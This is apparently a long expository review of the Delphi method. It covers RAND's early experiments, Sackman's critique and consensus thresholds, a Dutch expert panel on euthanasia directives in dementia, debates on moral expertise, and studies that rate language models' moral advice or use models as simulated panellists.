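The group's average confidence also helped predict its accuracy, although a single person's confidence did not. When the average self-rating was 3 or more and the first answers were close together, the group's median was typically off by about 15%. At the same level of confidence, the typical error was about 40% when the spread was moderate and a factor of 2.6 when it was wide. An organiser can calculate both measures without knowing the correct answers, so they could help identify questions that don't need another round.

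RAND's researchers could treat the students' confidence as evidence of accuracy only because they had first compared the two on questions with known answers. Researchers can't make that comparison for moral judgments because no almanac lists the correct answers. When people agree quickly and confidently that reading a partner's messages is wrong, the reason may be that it is obviously wrong, or that they all grew up with the same rule.

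### Feedback of numbers and feedback of reasons

A panellist who receives only numbers as feedback learns that other people disagree but not why. RAND's tests with students did not show that feedback with reasons helped more. In the comparison with meetings, the questionnaire groups exchanged reasons over four rounds, and their answers were most accurate in the second round and got worse afterwards.

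That comparison did not isolate the effect of the reasons, so Dalkey ran another with a control group. In the experimental group, students whose second answers were outside the first round's interquartile range wrote down their reasons, and the organisers sent a summary to the whole group before the third round. The control group received only medians and quartiles. Dalkey wrote that he could say "unequivocally" that adding the reasons produced no greater improvement than the medians and quartiles alone.

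The word is too strong for an experiment in which none of the changes was statistically significant. The result makes a large benefit unlikely, but a benefit as modest as that of feedback itself could easily have gone undetected. The students also had little information to share. Someone who argues that Africa must have had few telephones because it had few large cities is adding one guess to another. Dalkey himself noted that he had never given participants hard information as feedback, and that returns might diminish rapidly when people exchange opinions but not when they receive facts.

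Later work found more benefit in sharing reasons. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright compared people who received other panellists' reasons with people who received a statistical summary or no feedback. Those who saw reasons were less inclined to change their forecasts, but when they did, their forecasts tended to become more accurate. This is what one would expect if people move towards the group's number whether or not it is right, but follow a reason only if they find it convincing. A panel that exchanges reasons may therefore end with more disagreement than one that exchanges medians, without its forecasts being any worse.

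Dalkey also tried to get students to consider more factors by asking some of them two related questions along with each main one. Their answers seemed better in one experiment and worse in the other. When he varied the time limit, average error was lowest when students had about 30 seconds per question, and higher when they had one or two minutes. But the questions differed between time limits, and he warned against applying the result to more complex estimates.

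These findings don't automatically apply to moral questions, where reasons do more than support an estimate. When panellists judge whether a doctor may withhold a grim prognosis, one may point out that the patient has asked to know, which changes the case the others are judging. Another may argue that a doctor who decides for the patient treats an adult like a child, a consideration that some of the others had not weighed. Reasons don't play this role in almanac questions, because everyone already knows what would count as a correct answer and lacks only the figure.

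### Sackman's attack

RAND itself published the best-known criticism of the method, Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which judged Delphi by the standards of the time for designing tests, sampling people and interpreting results. Sackman concluded that conventional Delphi was unreliable and scientifically unvalidated, and that it should be replaced by more rigorous questionnaire methods, except when used informally to generate ideas. In the book version, *Delphi Critique*, he charged that organisers had no systematic way of defining or choosing experts, that laypeople's answers were often indistinguishable from those of experts, and that studies presented raw opinion as if it were prediction. He also argued that the consensus these studies reported was manipulated group suggestion.

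RAND's own experiments support part of this last charge. People were drawn more strongly towards the median than towards the truth, and groups converged more than their accuracy justified. But suggestion alone can't explain why the median moved towards the truth more often than away from it.

The criticism about laypeople is harder to assess. If laypeople do as well as experts on a question, the experts may be adding nothing, which is a problem for a study that relies on their authority. It is less of a problem for the Delphi procedure itself. Dalkey thought including less knowledgeable people did little harm, because they improved most between rounds and might know something the others didn't. It also isn't clear in advance who the experts on moral questions are, so a conclusion might be more credible if nurses, patients and ethicists gave the same answers.

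Defenders of Delphi replied the following year. Peter Goldschmidt agreed that many Delphi studies were badly done but objected that Sackman had confused the technique with its applications. This is a fair reply to examples of careless questionnaires, though a method that so many people use carelessly needs better safeguards. Joseph Coates argued that Sackman had missed the point, because the method's value lay in deliberative judgment, not in producing data.

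Coates's defence fits moral questions better, but it makes the final percentage of agreement less important. If the method is a way of deliberating, a study should be judged mainly by the quality of the reasons panellists exchanged. Anyone who cites the percentage as evidence still has to answer Sackman's demand for validation.

Sackman's *Delphi Critique* does not systematically compare the Delphi method with the techniques he wanted to replace it. Rowe and Wright's count of experiments later supplied part of that comparison. For forecasts and factual estimates, it rebuts the claim that the method was unvalidated.

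### Questions without an answer key

All these tests required a correct answer that was known by the time of scoring. Moral judgments can't be scored this way, so we can't assume that a second round improves them as often as it improves estimates.

Dalkey's experiments dealt only with facts, but organisations were already using the method for value judgments, for instance by asking managers to divide 100 points among a firm's objectives. He noted that most people saw no clear sense in which such judgments could be true. Yet managers who have listed a firm's objectives would hardly accept that any other list was just as good, so they seem to assume that theirs is in some sense correct. If there is a correct set of weights, his argument for the median also applies to value judgments.

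He proposed to test that assumption through three of its consequences:

- Individual judgments should not be arbitrary, so the group's answers should form a reasonable distribution and not be spread evenly or piled up at both ends.
- Answers should converge when people receive feedback.
- Two very similar groups should reach similar judgments and move in the same direction between rounds.

He described these tests as plans for future experiments. The tests are useful mainly when a judgment fails them. For example, if two similar panels of clinicians reach opposite conclusions about withholding a prognosis, a consensus from either panel reflects little more than who was on it.

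Passing these tests proves much less, because a panel can agree and still be wrong. If a panel of slaveholders had been asked in 1850 whether it is permissible to own people, their answers would probably have clustered closely, converged further after feedback and matched those of a second panel of slaveholders. The convergence test is especially weak, because Dalkey's own experiments had shown that people move towards a group's median even when it is wrong. Failing the tests can also mislead, because when people disagree deeply about abortion, their answers pile up at both ends, but one side may still be right.

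In a footnote, Dalkey mentions some evidence that people converge very little when they take a question to be about their own feelings. That makes sense, since other people's answers contain no information about one's own feelings. The wording of a moral question may therefore affect how much a panel agrees. Panellists asked whether they would be comfortable withholding a prognosis can ignore the median, while those asked whether it is wrong may treat the median as evidence and move towards it, even if both groups started with the same opinions.

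## Delphi panels on ethical questions in bioethics

In 2023 a Delphi panel of medical, ethical and legal experts judged eleven statements about euthanasia for people with advanced dementia and reached consensus on seven. *Seeking consensus on dilemmas related to euthanasia in dementia* (de Boer, Coers and colleagues, 2025) gives the panel's reasons as well as its percentages, so readers can see what the agreement consisted of.

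Dutch law has regulated euthanasia since 2002. A doctor must meet six conditions, including that the request is voluntary and well considered and that the suffering is unbearable with no prospect of improvement. A person can also write the request in advance, and this directive can replace an oral request once the person can no longer decide. Suppose a woman writes at 70 that she wants euthanasia when she stops recognising her children. At 78 she doesn't recognise them, but she hums along to the radio and pushes the doctor's hand away. The law applies the conditions to her "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes) but doesn't specify the changes, so her doctor has to work them out. Doctors seldom act on such directives, and did so in six cases in 2022.

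### How the panel worked

The research team listed more than 60 candidates and emailed them until 31 had agreed to take part, replacing anyone who declined with someone of a similar profile. Two withdrew early, although the article later counts 30 panellists, a third from each field. Twenty-six took part in all three rounds. The team excluded people affiliated with advocacy groups and did not include people with dementia, which they list as a limitation. Excluding people from advocacy groups protects the panel's independence, but it also removes some of the people least likely to join a consensus.

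Panellists rated ten statements, written by the team, on a four-point scale from "agree" to "disagree" with no neutral point. They also gave reasons, and could declare that they lacked the expertise to answer. Before the next round, everyone received the level of agreement and the other panellists' arguments, anonymously and unedited. A RAND organiser would have summarised the arguments. Sharing them in full makes it harder for the organiser to leave out an inconvenient one, but gives panellists more to read. Schifano and Niederberger (2025), in *How Delphi studies in the health sciences find consensus*, warn that some panellists may take in only the first arguments they see.

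The team decided in advance that consensus required 80% of panellists on one side, with arguments that pointed the same way. They chose this threshold because the subject was sensitive. They merged "agree" with "agree more than disagree", so slight agreement counted as much as full agreement. The table shows the percentage of panellists who agreed with each statement, in shortened form, when it was last scored.

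| Statement | Legal | Ethical | Medical | Overall | Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. "Mutatis mutandis" is not clear enough for doctors | 56 | 75 | 89 | 73 | No |
| 2. Doctors should never ignore the patient's current expressions and behaviour | 71 | 89 | 100 | 87 | Yes |
| 3. A wish to live, however inarticulate, takes precedence over the directive | 57 | 89 | 100 | 82 | Yes |
| 4. Euthanasia requires current communication, verbal or not, between doctor and patient | 25 | 63 | 89 | 59 | No |
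| 5. If communication is impossible, the doctor can get clarity from family, carers and others | 88 | 50 | 56 | 64 | No |
| 6A. Oral requests require strict decisional capacity, with or without a directive | 0 | 43 | 33 | 25 | No |
| 6B. A directive can support the discussion of an oral request | 88 | 100 | 89 | 92 | Yes |
| 7. "If I have to be admitted to a nursing home, then I want euthanasia" is infeasible as a directive | 88 | 89 | 100 | 92 | Yes |
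| 8. A representative cannot take this decision for the patient | 88 | 89 | 89 | 88 | Yes |
| 9. If suffering comes from problem behaviour, doctors should apply the guideline on it | 100 | 100 | 89 | 96 | Yes |
| 10. If such behaviour resists treatment, doctors should also consider the options in the sedation guide | 80 | 71 | 100 | 84 | Yes |

Statement 3 passed narrowly, and three of the seven legal panellists opposed it, so "consensus" is a generous description. These three argued that a directive is an "empty shell" if any later sign of a wish to live overrides it, and that when a patient's behaviour is inconsistent, it is unbalanced to give signs of wanting to live more weight than the wish to die. The majority thought the present person deserves protection from an earlier self who could not foresee what life with dementia would be like. De Boer and colleagues add that decisions with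 graver consequences require more capacity. On that view, a patient may still be capable of a wish to live after losing the capacity to request death, which answers at least part of the objection about balance.

Panellists disagreed most over statement 4. Medical panellists said that without some communication they could not establish that the suffering was unbearable. Legal panellists replied that the law on directives exists precisely for patients who can no longer communicate. Both could be right, because the medical panellists were mainly describing what a doctor can justify and the legal panellists what the law permits, and "prerequisite" can refer to either. But some of the disagreement was plainly moral. One ethicist objected that doctors should not impose their ethics on patients who have ranked their own interests in a directive.

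de Boer and colleagues reported dissent well by the standards of the field. They printed each group's percentage and set counterarguments beside supporting ones, with a letter for the speaker's profession. They did not count how many people made each argument, so an objection from one panellist looks the same as an objection from six.

The results for statements 9 and 10 leave out panellists, mostly lawyers and ethicists, who said they lacked expertise. The group percentages imply that 18 of the remaining 21 agreed with statement 10. Those 18 are 69% of the 26 people who rated statement 1 in the same round. Leaving out people who don't know a guideline is sensible, but "consensus" here means consensus among those who do.

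### A statement that changed between rounds

The study began with ten statements and ended with eleven. The results list statement 6 as 6A and 6B, so the team probably split it or added a related statement.

All nine legal panellists disagreed with 6A in the last round. Yet one legal panellist argued that high standards of capacity apply however many directives a patient has written, which is almost exactly what 6A claims. The article includes arguments from every round but percentages only from the last; the earlier percentages are in an online supplement. This panellist may therefore have agreed with 6A at first and then changed their mind, or may have dropped out before the final scoring.

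Panellists gave different reasons for rejecting statement 6A. A lawyer argued that its very strict test conflicts with the United Nations convention on the rights of people with disabilities. Two others rejected the idea that a directive makes no difference. An ethicist thought a directive could make up for some loss of capacity, and a medical panellist said that a wish consistent with the patient's earlier account helps a doctor assess capacity. Somebody could accept the lawyer's objection without accepting the other two, or the reverse, so the votes against 6A did not amount to support for a shared alternative. The team noted that the statement had two parts and that panellists had different situations in mind. Statement 6B covered only whether a directive can help in discussing an oral request, and 92% agreed. Agreement came from narrowing the question, and the percentage alone does not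 show that anyone had been persuaded.

Wording matters in the same way in *Re-defining professionalism in medicine in an era of rapid change*, a Delphi study of doctors' obligations. Of 51 items, 19 reached consensus in the first round and four more in the second. The most common reasons recorded for first-round failures were that an item lacked context or repeated another. Nearly all of the panel (97%) rated "Speak honestly with patients" essential. That rating gives little guidance to a doctor deciding whether to withhold a grim prognosis, because a panellist can think honesty essential and still make an exception for a patient who has asked not to know. Adding the missing context could reduce agreement as easily as increase it.

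Panellists don't always converge when they rerate moral questions after seeing each other's reasons. *Identifying Differences in Frames of Reference That Are Hard to Reconcile*, a Dutch Delphi study of care for people with multiple problems, had three waves of two rounds each. Panellists saw each other's scores and justifications, but the overall consensus score only went from 55% to 56% in the first wave, and stayed at 60% in the second and 61% in the third. The organisers saw no point in a third round. Small shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out. Still, these panellists moved much less than RAND's students did on almanac questions, perhaps because they didn't see a colleague's rating as evidence of what good care is.

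### Why a pass at 75% is a convention

The best-known source for the 75% figure is *Defining consensus* (2014), a review of 100 Delphi studies by Diamond and colleagues. Researchers claimed to assess consensus in nearly all the studies but defined it in only 72. Percentage agreement was the most common definition, and the median threshold among studies that used it was 75%. The review recorded which thresholds researchers used, but did not test whether statements with 75% support are more often right, or more useful in practice, than those with 70%.

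Some researchers choose a consensus threshold because other Delphi studies use it. *Delirium education priorities for healthcare professional students* set its threshold at 75% for this reason. Schifano and Niederberger, who reviewed 287 health studies, also found a median of 75%, although more studies used 70% (87 studies) or 80% (67) than 75% (49). *Assessing Intellectual Disability in Culturally and Linguistically Diverse Adults* chose 85% because its panel was small, and reported items below that level as a divergence of opinion. In *Defining Critical Emergency Medicine (CrEM)*, the steering committee settled on more than 90% only after seeing high agreement in the first round. A committee that chooses its threshold after seeing results can determine which items pass, even unintentionally.

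The choice of threshold matters most in small panels. Suppose three-quarters of all suitable experts agree with a statement and an organiser picks 25 of them at random. The statement will pass a 75% threshold (19 votes) about 56% of the time and an 80% threshold (20 votes) about 38% of the time. Two honest organisers studying the same profession could easily report different answers about whether it has a consensus.

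Statement 6A in the euthanasia study is an even closer case, because whether it would have passed at 75% depends on how the percentage is calculated. The article gives 76% disagreement, which is 19 of 25 panellists and would have passed. But most of the article's overall figures match the mean of the three groups' percentages, not the share of all panellists. For instance, 21 of 25 panellists (84%) agreed with statement 3, but the article prints 82%, the mean of the groups. Calculated that way, disagreement with 6A was 74.6% and would have failed. The method of averaging didn't affect any result at the 80% threshold the team had chosen. However, if any one supporter of statement 3 had voted the other way, the statement would have failed under the group mean, while a plain count would have left it at exactly 80%.

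Rodrigues, Silvestre and Martins (2026), in *Information and counselling on post-mortem reproduction*, used a 70% threshold for questions about having a child with a dead partner's sperm, eggs or embryos. They invited members of two professional societies, whose mailing lists held nearly 9,700 addresses. Thirty-nine specialists answered the opening question, and 27 rated the resulting statements. A minimum period of mourning before treatment received 72%, probably 18 of 25 votes, so one vote fewer would have put it below the threshold. At least four other statements passed with 70.8%, and all five would have failed at 75%. A mourning period of at least a year received only 60%, even though an ethics task force of the larger society had recommended it. The panel rated each statement only once, because the last round was for ranking those that had passed. These percentages are therefore much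 like one-round averages, except that the statements came from an exchange of ideas.

The rating scale can also affect which items reach consensus. Schifano and Niederberger describe a comparison of three-, five- and nine-point scales, all with a 75% cut-off, in which the five-point scale produced the least consensus and the nine-point scale the most. The scales counted different numbers of points as agreement, so the cut-offs were not equivalent. They also cite an experiment in which panellists moved towards the group more readily when the feedback showed agreement above 75%. An item just above the cut-off may therefore gain support in the next round because panellists see that it passed.

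### Delphi studies that look for disagreement

Some Delphi studies aim to draw out disagreement rather than reach consensus. Murray Turoff, an American information scientist, proposed the policy Delphi in 1970 to bring out the strongest opposing views on a policy. His panellists rated each option's desirability and feasibility separately, and also rated the importance of arguments and their confidence in claims. Separate ratings can show that one person rejects an option because it is wrong and another only because it is impractical. Statement 7 of the euthanasia study conflates these two objections by calling a kind of directive "infeasible".

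Some researchers in genetics use this version of the method. *Investigative genetic genealogy practices warranting policy attention*, a study of how police trace suspects through relatives' DNA, describes its goal as a range of options with reasons for and against each. The panel for *Policy options to facilitate cancer genomic variant data sharing* included patients and families as well as scholars, because panellists did not have to be technical experts. A study that looks for disagreement can still produce a practical result. For *An ethical code for collecting, using and transferring sensitive health data*, researchers in Singapore left room for dissent in interviews and a survey, then held a workshop that produced a code.

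Kate Millar and colleagues adapted the Delphi method for ethics in *Developing the ethical delphi* (2007), as part of a European project on tools for judging biotechnology in farming and food. The organiser of an ethical Delphi maps the issues and arguments that the experts raise, including any lasting disagreements. If the Dutch panel had run an ethical Delphi, statement 4 would have been one of its main results, because it revealed two incompatible views of what a directive is for.

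Organisers can go further and reduce the pressure on panellists to agree with each other. The Finnish study *System's Crisis Resilience as a Societal Crisis* deliberately set its experts' arguments against each other to avoid groupthink. In *The ethical considerations of primordial pandemic prevention from a one health perspective*, the second-round questionnaire described the considerations raised in the first round but left out how many people had raised each one, so panellists did not learn which were popular. This seems a good precaution for moral questions, given how strongly RAND's students were drawn to their group's median.

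### What the reporting guidelines ask for

Two guidelines are meant to help readers see choices of this kind. CREDES, which Saskia Jünger and colleagues published in 2017 for palliative care, covers both conducting and reporting a Delphi study. It recommends that organisers justify using the method, define consensus in advance where that is reasonable, pilot their materials and say how they will treat items that do not reach consensus. It advises reporting each round separately, so readers can follow how agreement developed, and suggests that outsiders review the result. It states that consensus does not make an answer correct and that stable disagreement is informative.

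ACCORD, by William Gattrell and colleagues (2024), is a 35-item checklist for any formal consensus method in biomedicine. It covers only reporting. Organisers should state how they chose panellists, what part patients or the public played, what feedback they gave panellists, how many people responded in each round, how they defined consensus and why, which items they dropped, and who funded the work. Neither guideline sets a percentage for consensus, so an organiser could follow both and still choose a threshold only because others had used it.

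By these standards, the euthanasia study does well on recruitment, feedback and setting a consensus threshold in advance, but less well on showing change between rounds. The article states that no data are available, but a deposit record by de Boer (2025), *Replication Data for DALT (Dementia, Advance directives and Life Termination) Project*, lists data from a Delphi study.

The reporting guidelines themselves rest partly on expert agreement. *Delphi studies in social and health sciences* describes the three-round Delphi study that produced a newer one, DELPHISTAR. Of 934 experts invited, 91 completed the first round and 56 the last. Using a Delphi study to set standards for Delphi studies is circular, but this is fairly harmless for a reporting checklist, because readers can judge for themselves whether an item such as the response rate would be useful to know.

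### Whether agreement among ethicists is evidence

A sceptic can accept every percentage in a Delphi study and still deny that they have any bearing on what doctors ought to do. Unlike weather forecasters, ethicists have no record of correct verdicts to point to, and ten who agree may just have read the same books or come from the same part of society.

The philosopher Peter Singer gave the best-known argument on the other side in "Moral Experts" (1972). He argued that moral philosophers are used to spotting bad arguments, understand moral concepts and theories, and have time to collect facts and think about them, so they should reach sound conclusions more often than people without these advantages. This argument depends only on careful reasoning improving moral judgment a little, not on philosophers having special moral perception. A sceptic who denies that reasoning helps even this much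 has no reason to trust their own moral reasoning either.

Singer also thinks knowledge of the facts matters, though, which is a reason to put doctors and lawyers on the panel as well as ethicists. His argument is about individuals, so agreement among panellists adds to it only to the extent that they reach their views separately. Disagreement also limits how reliable the panellists can be. If statement 4 has a right answer, at least ten of the 25 people who rated it got it wrong.

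In his reply, "Why Moral Philosophers Are Not and Should Not Be Moral Experts" (2011), David Archard rejected several common arguments for scepticism about philosophers' moral expertise, including the argument from their disagreements. He argued instead that modern moral theories are anchored in common-sense moral judgments. A philosopher tests her theory against convictions that ordinary people already have and use, so she cannot claim to know common-sense morality better than they do. He added that even if philosophers have a limited expertise in developing such judgments, they shouldn't want others to defer to it, because people should run their own lives and govern themselves.

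Archard's first argument does not fully support the claim in his title. People who share the same moral convictions can differ in how well they see what follows from them, just as chess players who know the same rules differ in how far ahead they see. A philosopher might notice, for example, that two convictions everybody shares conflict in the case of a patient with dementia. This skill in drawing consequences is close to what Singer described. Archard's argument works better against a vote given without reasons. If an ethicist's advantage lies in seeing where an argument leads, she can show other people the argument, and they need not take her rating on trust. His political argument holds whether or not moral experts exist, and it is strongest for decisions as personal as when to die.

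Experiments have since tested whether trained philosophers' moral judgments are more stable than other people's. In "Expertise in Moral Reasoning?" (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave pairs of moral puzzles, in varying order, to professional philosophers, other academics and people outside universities. In one pair, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone intervenes. One case involves diverting it onto a track where it will kill one person, and the other involves pushing a man into its path. People who have just considered the push tend to judge the diversion more harshly than people who consider the diversion first. The order affected philosophers' judgments about as much as everyone else's. It also affected which general principles philosophers endorsed afterwards, such as the doctrine that causing a harm as a side effect can be permissible even when using that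 harm as a means would be wrong.

In a 2015 follow-up, Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait and asked them to think about other versions of the case. Order effects did not shrink, even among philosophers who reported expertise on that problem. The results concern a few artificial puzzles, and philosophers may be better at other things, such as finding the flaw in a published argument. But the order of the cases should not change a verdict, and the advantages Singer described did not prevent it from doing so.

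Order effects matter for Delphi questionnaires, which put related statements one after another. A panellist who has just agreed in statement 2 that a patient's expressions should never be ignored may find it harder to deny in statement 3 that an expressed wish to live comes first. De Boer and colleagues do not report varying the order. Schifano and Niederberger cite a recommendation to randomise questions, based on research in which the order of topics affected both patients' and professionals' ratings. An organiser can also reverse the order in the second round and see whose ratings change with it. Neither experiment tested whether other people's objections would make philosophers' judgments more stable, as exchanging reasons in a Delphi study might.

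### What a panel offers if there are no moral experts

If the sceptics are right, 80% agreement on a statement gives a doctor no reason to think it true, but much of the euthanasia study would still be useful. Some of the panel's reasons are matters of fact or law that a doctor can check. For example, a representative cannot legally request euthanasia for someone else. Admission to a nursing home is not the same as unbearable suffering, so a directive that mentions only admission leaves one of the law's conditions unproven. The doctor of the woman who hums along to the radio could use the panel's arguments to find considerations she had missed and to explain her decision, whichever way she decides. De Boer and colleagues recommend using the arguments this way.

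The panel also found that most of its medical members hesitated to act on a directive without any communication, while most of the lawyers did not think the law required communication. Individual doctors might have thought this hesitation was only their own. A legislator could rewrite the provision, and a medical association could tell people what a directive is likely to achieve before they sign one.

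People need a common rule for some questions even if no particular rule is uniquely right. If each fertility clinic set its own waiting period for bereaved partners, clinics would treat similar people differently. A panel can propose a rule, but the case for following it depends on who had a say and whether the panel answered objections. Specialists have no special claim to decide the rule alone. Schifano and Niederberger found that only about a quarter of panels included affected people, such as patients. A widow who has to wait a year before treatment could reasonably ask why a panel made up mostly of embryologists and physicians should set that wait.

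## How panels judge the moral answers of current AI systems

Researchers usually evaluate a language model's moral advice by asking people to rate it once, alone, and then averaging the ratings, even when the raters are ethicists. No known study has had a Delphi panel rate AI systems' moral answers over several rounds, although one may exist.

*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) compared a model's advice with a newspaper ethicist's. In *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025), laypeople compared the moral reasoning of models, laypeople and philosophers. For *MoReBench* (2025), experts in moral philosophy wrote the criteria for scoring models' reasoning. The closest true Delphi study, *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials*, is about a planned use of AI. The table shows what the judges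 in each study did.

| | Judges | Question | Did they see others' answers or reasons? | Could they revise? | Handling of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meincke and colleagues, first study | 100 laypeople, 69 business students, 17 ethics experts | How useful is this advice, or which of two pieces is more useful? | No | No | Statistical model of all the ratings |
| Kilov and colleagues | 590 laypeople, then 586 others | Which of two answers does each of five tasks better? | No | No | Statistical model of all the choices |
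| *MoReBench* | 53 experts in moral philosophy | What should good reasoning about this dilemma include or avoid? | A reviewer saw the first expert's criteria | The reviewer could add and edit criteria | Reviewer's edits, then a check by the research team |
| *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* | Experts from several fields; 12 to 15 planned | What ethical issues does a trial of an autonomous eye-screening system for children raise? | Yes, a summary after the first survey | Yes, in a second survey and a final meeting | Organisers looked for both consensus and dissent |

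The clinical-trials panel had repeated rounds and controlled feedback, though it gave up some anonymity by meeting online at the end. A panel could use much the same method to judge a model's advice to a doctor about withholding a grim prognosis. Members would rate the advice, read each other's objections, and then rate it again. *Artificial Intelligence in Spiritual Care* also used a two-round Delphi design to study AI in the work of chaplains and similar professionals.

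### Advice compared with a newspaper ethicist's

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral dilemmas in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. Danica Dillion and colleagues, two of them at the institute that built the Delphi model, recruited 900 people online to rate his advice and advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Scientific American reported that these evaluators found the model's advice "more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct". In their preprint, Dillion and colleagues concluded that language models had in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning. The ratings support only the narrower claim that the evaluators preferred GPT-4o's advice.

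Another problem is that some of those columns may have been in GPT-4o's training data, as Meincke and colleagues point out. In their own study, they tested GPT-4 on 20 dilemmas that the newspaper published after the model's release. They also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, so that its style would not give it an advantage.

The judges in the study by Meincke and colleagues did not know who had written the advice. Asked to choose between two pieces, laypeople preferred the model's 59.6% of the time, the experts (academics and clergy) 55.5% and the business students 51.3%. Only the laypeople's preference was statistically significant. Meincke and colleagues write that the experts judged the model's advice as equally valuable, but only 11 experts made these choices, and another six rated single pieces of advice. The 95% confidence interval for how often a typical expert would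 prefer the model's advice runs from 34% to 75%, which is too wide to establish that experts consider the two equally good.

A second experiment, with 642 laypeople, tested whether knowing the source of moral advice affects which advice people choose. One group saw only the dilemmas and chose the AI as the adviser they would want 27.4% of the time. A second group read both pieces of advice with their sources marked and chose the AI's 46.8% of the time. A third group read the same advice unmarked and chose the AI's 53.7% of the time. The first increase is hard to interpret because the question also changed, from whose advice people wanted to which advice was more useful. The seven-point gap between the last two groups is clearer evidence that knowing the source matters, because only the labels differed. This is a reason to hide the source from panels that judge AI answers.

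Panellists can still see an answer's style when its source is hidden. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) found that 299 American adults who did not know the source rated GPT-4's moral evaluations above those written by university undergraduates. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the model's advantage to its language. If that is right, people who rate an answer only once can favour a well-written answer over a better-argued one. Exchanging reasons might help, since panellists would have to defend a high rating on grounds other than fluency.

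### Comparing the reasoning instead of the verdict

Kilov and colleagues divided moral competence into five tasks: finding the morally relevant features of a case, weighing them, giving reasons why they matter, reaching a conclusion, and noticing what further information is needed. Their assessors read pairs of answers and chose the better one on each task, without knowing that language models had written some of them.

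In the first experiment, which used 12 cases from published research, all six models did at least as well as laypeople on every task. For the second, the researchers wrote 12 new cases that hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones, and three models did worse than laypeople at finding the relevant facts. Published cases seem to make models look more capable than they are because the writers have already removed irrelevant details. The models may also have seen some of those cases in training.

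The reversal was moderate. For finding relevant features, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from winning about 53% of its comparisons with lay answers in the first experiment to about 41% in the second. These percentages come from the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each source of answers a strength *β* and sets the strength of lay answers at 0. The model assumes that a source with strength *β* beats the lay answers with probability e^*β* / (1 + e^*β*). Claude's strength was 0.14 in the first experiment and −0.35 in the second.

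The second experiment also included answers by professional philosophers, which the assessors did not rate significantly above the lay answers on any task. This is another awkward result for those who think philosophers are moral experts, but the researchers had picked the best of several lay answers to each case, so the philosophers' answers were compared with unusually good lay ones. The assessors were also laypeople and could have missed strengths that a philosopher would notice.

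On average, about 73% of the assessors who made the same comparison chose the same answer. Kilov and colleagues call this good consistency, and their simulation shows that it exceeds chance. But agreement by chance is high in small groups. If eight people each toss a coin, an average of 64% of them get the more common result, so 73% leaves a lot of disagreement.

### Criteria written by philosophers

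*MoReBench* uses criteria written by experts instead of asking judges to agree on a verdict. The experts, nearly two-thirds of whom had doctorates, wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, at least 20 for each. They weighted every criterion from −3 (critically detrimental) to +3 (critically important). In the prognosis case, an expert might give +3 for considering whether the patient wants to know and −3 for recommending that the doctor falsify the medical record.

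A second expert then reviewed each set of criteria. This is closer to a Delphi round than anything in the two rating studies, because the reviewer saw a colleague's judgment and could respond to it. It still falls well short of one, since each set reflects the views of two experts and a research team, and a third expert might have written a noticeably different list.

In a small test, experts wrote good arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions to 30 dilemmas. The two sets scored almost the same, 0.53 and 0.55 out of 1, which suggests that the criteria do not favour one conclusion. But even these arguments got only about half the available score, which gives some idea of how demanding the lists are. Five hundred words may be too few to cover 20 points, or experts may disagree about which points are essential, and in either case a model that scores 0.5 has not necessarily reasoned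 badly.

Another language model scored the models' answers, after the researchers had compared it with human graders on 100 dilemmas. Two experts graded the same answers independently and agreed well. Where they differed, the researchers chose one expert's grades at random as the correct ones, without asking the two to discuss their disagreement. This is a reasonable way to test a grading program, but it discards whatever the other expert had noticed.

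The 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. These figures are based on the models' "thinking traces" (the reasoning they write before answering) or summaries of them. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) describes a follow-up in which models wrote their own criteria for 100 of the dilemmas. The best models, mostly newer ones, covered 89% of the experts' considerations. Models therefore seem able to list many considerations that they leave out when asked only for an answer, although some of the difference may come from improvements in the newer models.

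### What "consensus" refers to

The word "consensus" can make such studies sound more alike than they are. In *MedEthicEval* (2025), a test of models' knowledge of Chinese medical ethics, "professional consensus" means that five senior experts looked at models' output and then agreed on how to score the answers. In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, three researchers annotated 60 dilemmas separately and then "reached consensus" on how difficult each one was and which ethical principles it involved, but their consensus did not cover what a doctor should do.

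Other evaluations use the majority of separate judgments as the human view. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that Claude, Anthropic's model, matched the majority label of human annotators in 88.9% of moral cases. As in the crowd's evaluation of the Delphi model, a label that barely won counts the same as a unanimous one. None of these procedures is improper, but readers who see "expert consensus" should check whether the experts talked to each other and what they agreed about.

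### Language models as panellists

Some researchers have replaced the human panel with AI. Pantanowitz, Manko and colleagues (2026), in *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, repeated a Delphi study on the future of AI in pathology, using three language models in place of its 24 experts. They put each of its 180 questions to a model five times and treated the five answers as a panel. Experts in a Delphi study receive feedback between rounds, but the model received none between answers, so this "Delphi-GPT" is repeated one-shot questioning rather than a Delphi process.

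The human experts had agreed on 78% of the questions. Each model's answers agreed with one another on 83% to 100%, depending on the model and its "temperature", a setting that controls how much its answers vary. At the lowest temperature, Llama 3's answers agreed on all 180 questions, including the 39 on which the experts had not. Pantanowitz and colleagues warn that such agreement reflects a model's internal consistency and is not evidence that its answers are valid.

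They also conclude that higher temperatures brought the models closer to the experts, because fewer of the differences were statistically significant. That inference is doubtful, since more variable answers make a difference harder to detect, especially with only five answers per question. GPT-4's median matched the experts' on barely more questions at the middle temperature (46.7%) than at the lowest (46.1%).

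Other simulations give the model different roles to play. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), the panel consists of 50 "virtual experts", all GPT-4o-mini. They share 40 roles, such as "Economist - Macroeconomics", so ten roles appear twice. *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025) uses one model for every part, with different instructions and permitted actions. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) follows the Delphi method most closely. Its simulated experts give estimates with written reasons, receive anonymous feedback and answer again. All three papers concern forecasts or risks, not moral questions.

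### Why fifty copies are not fifty judges

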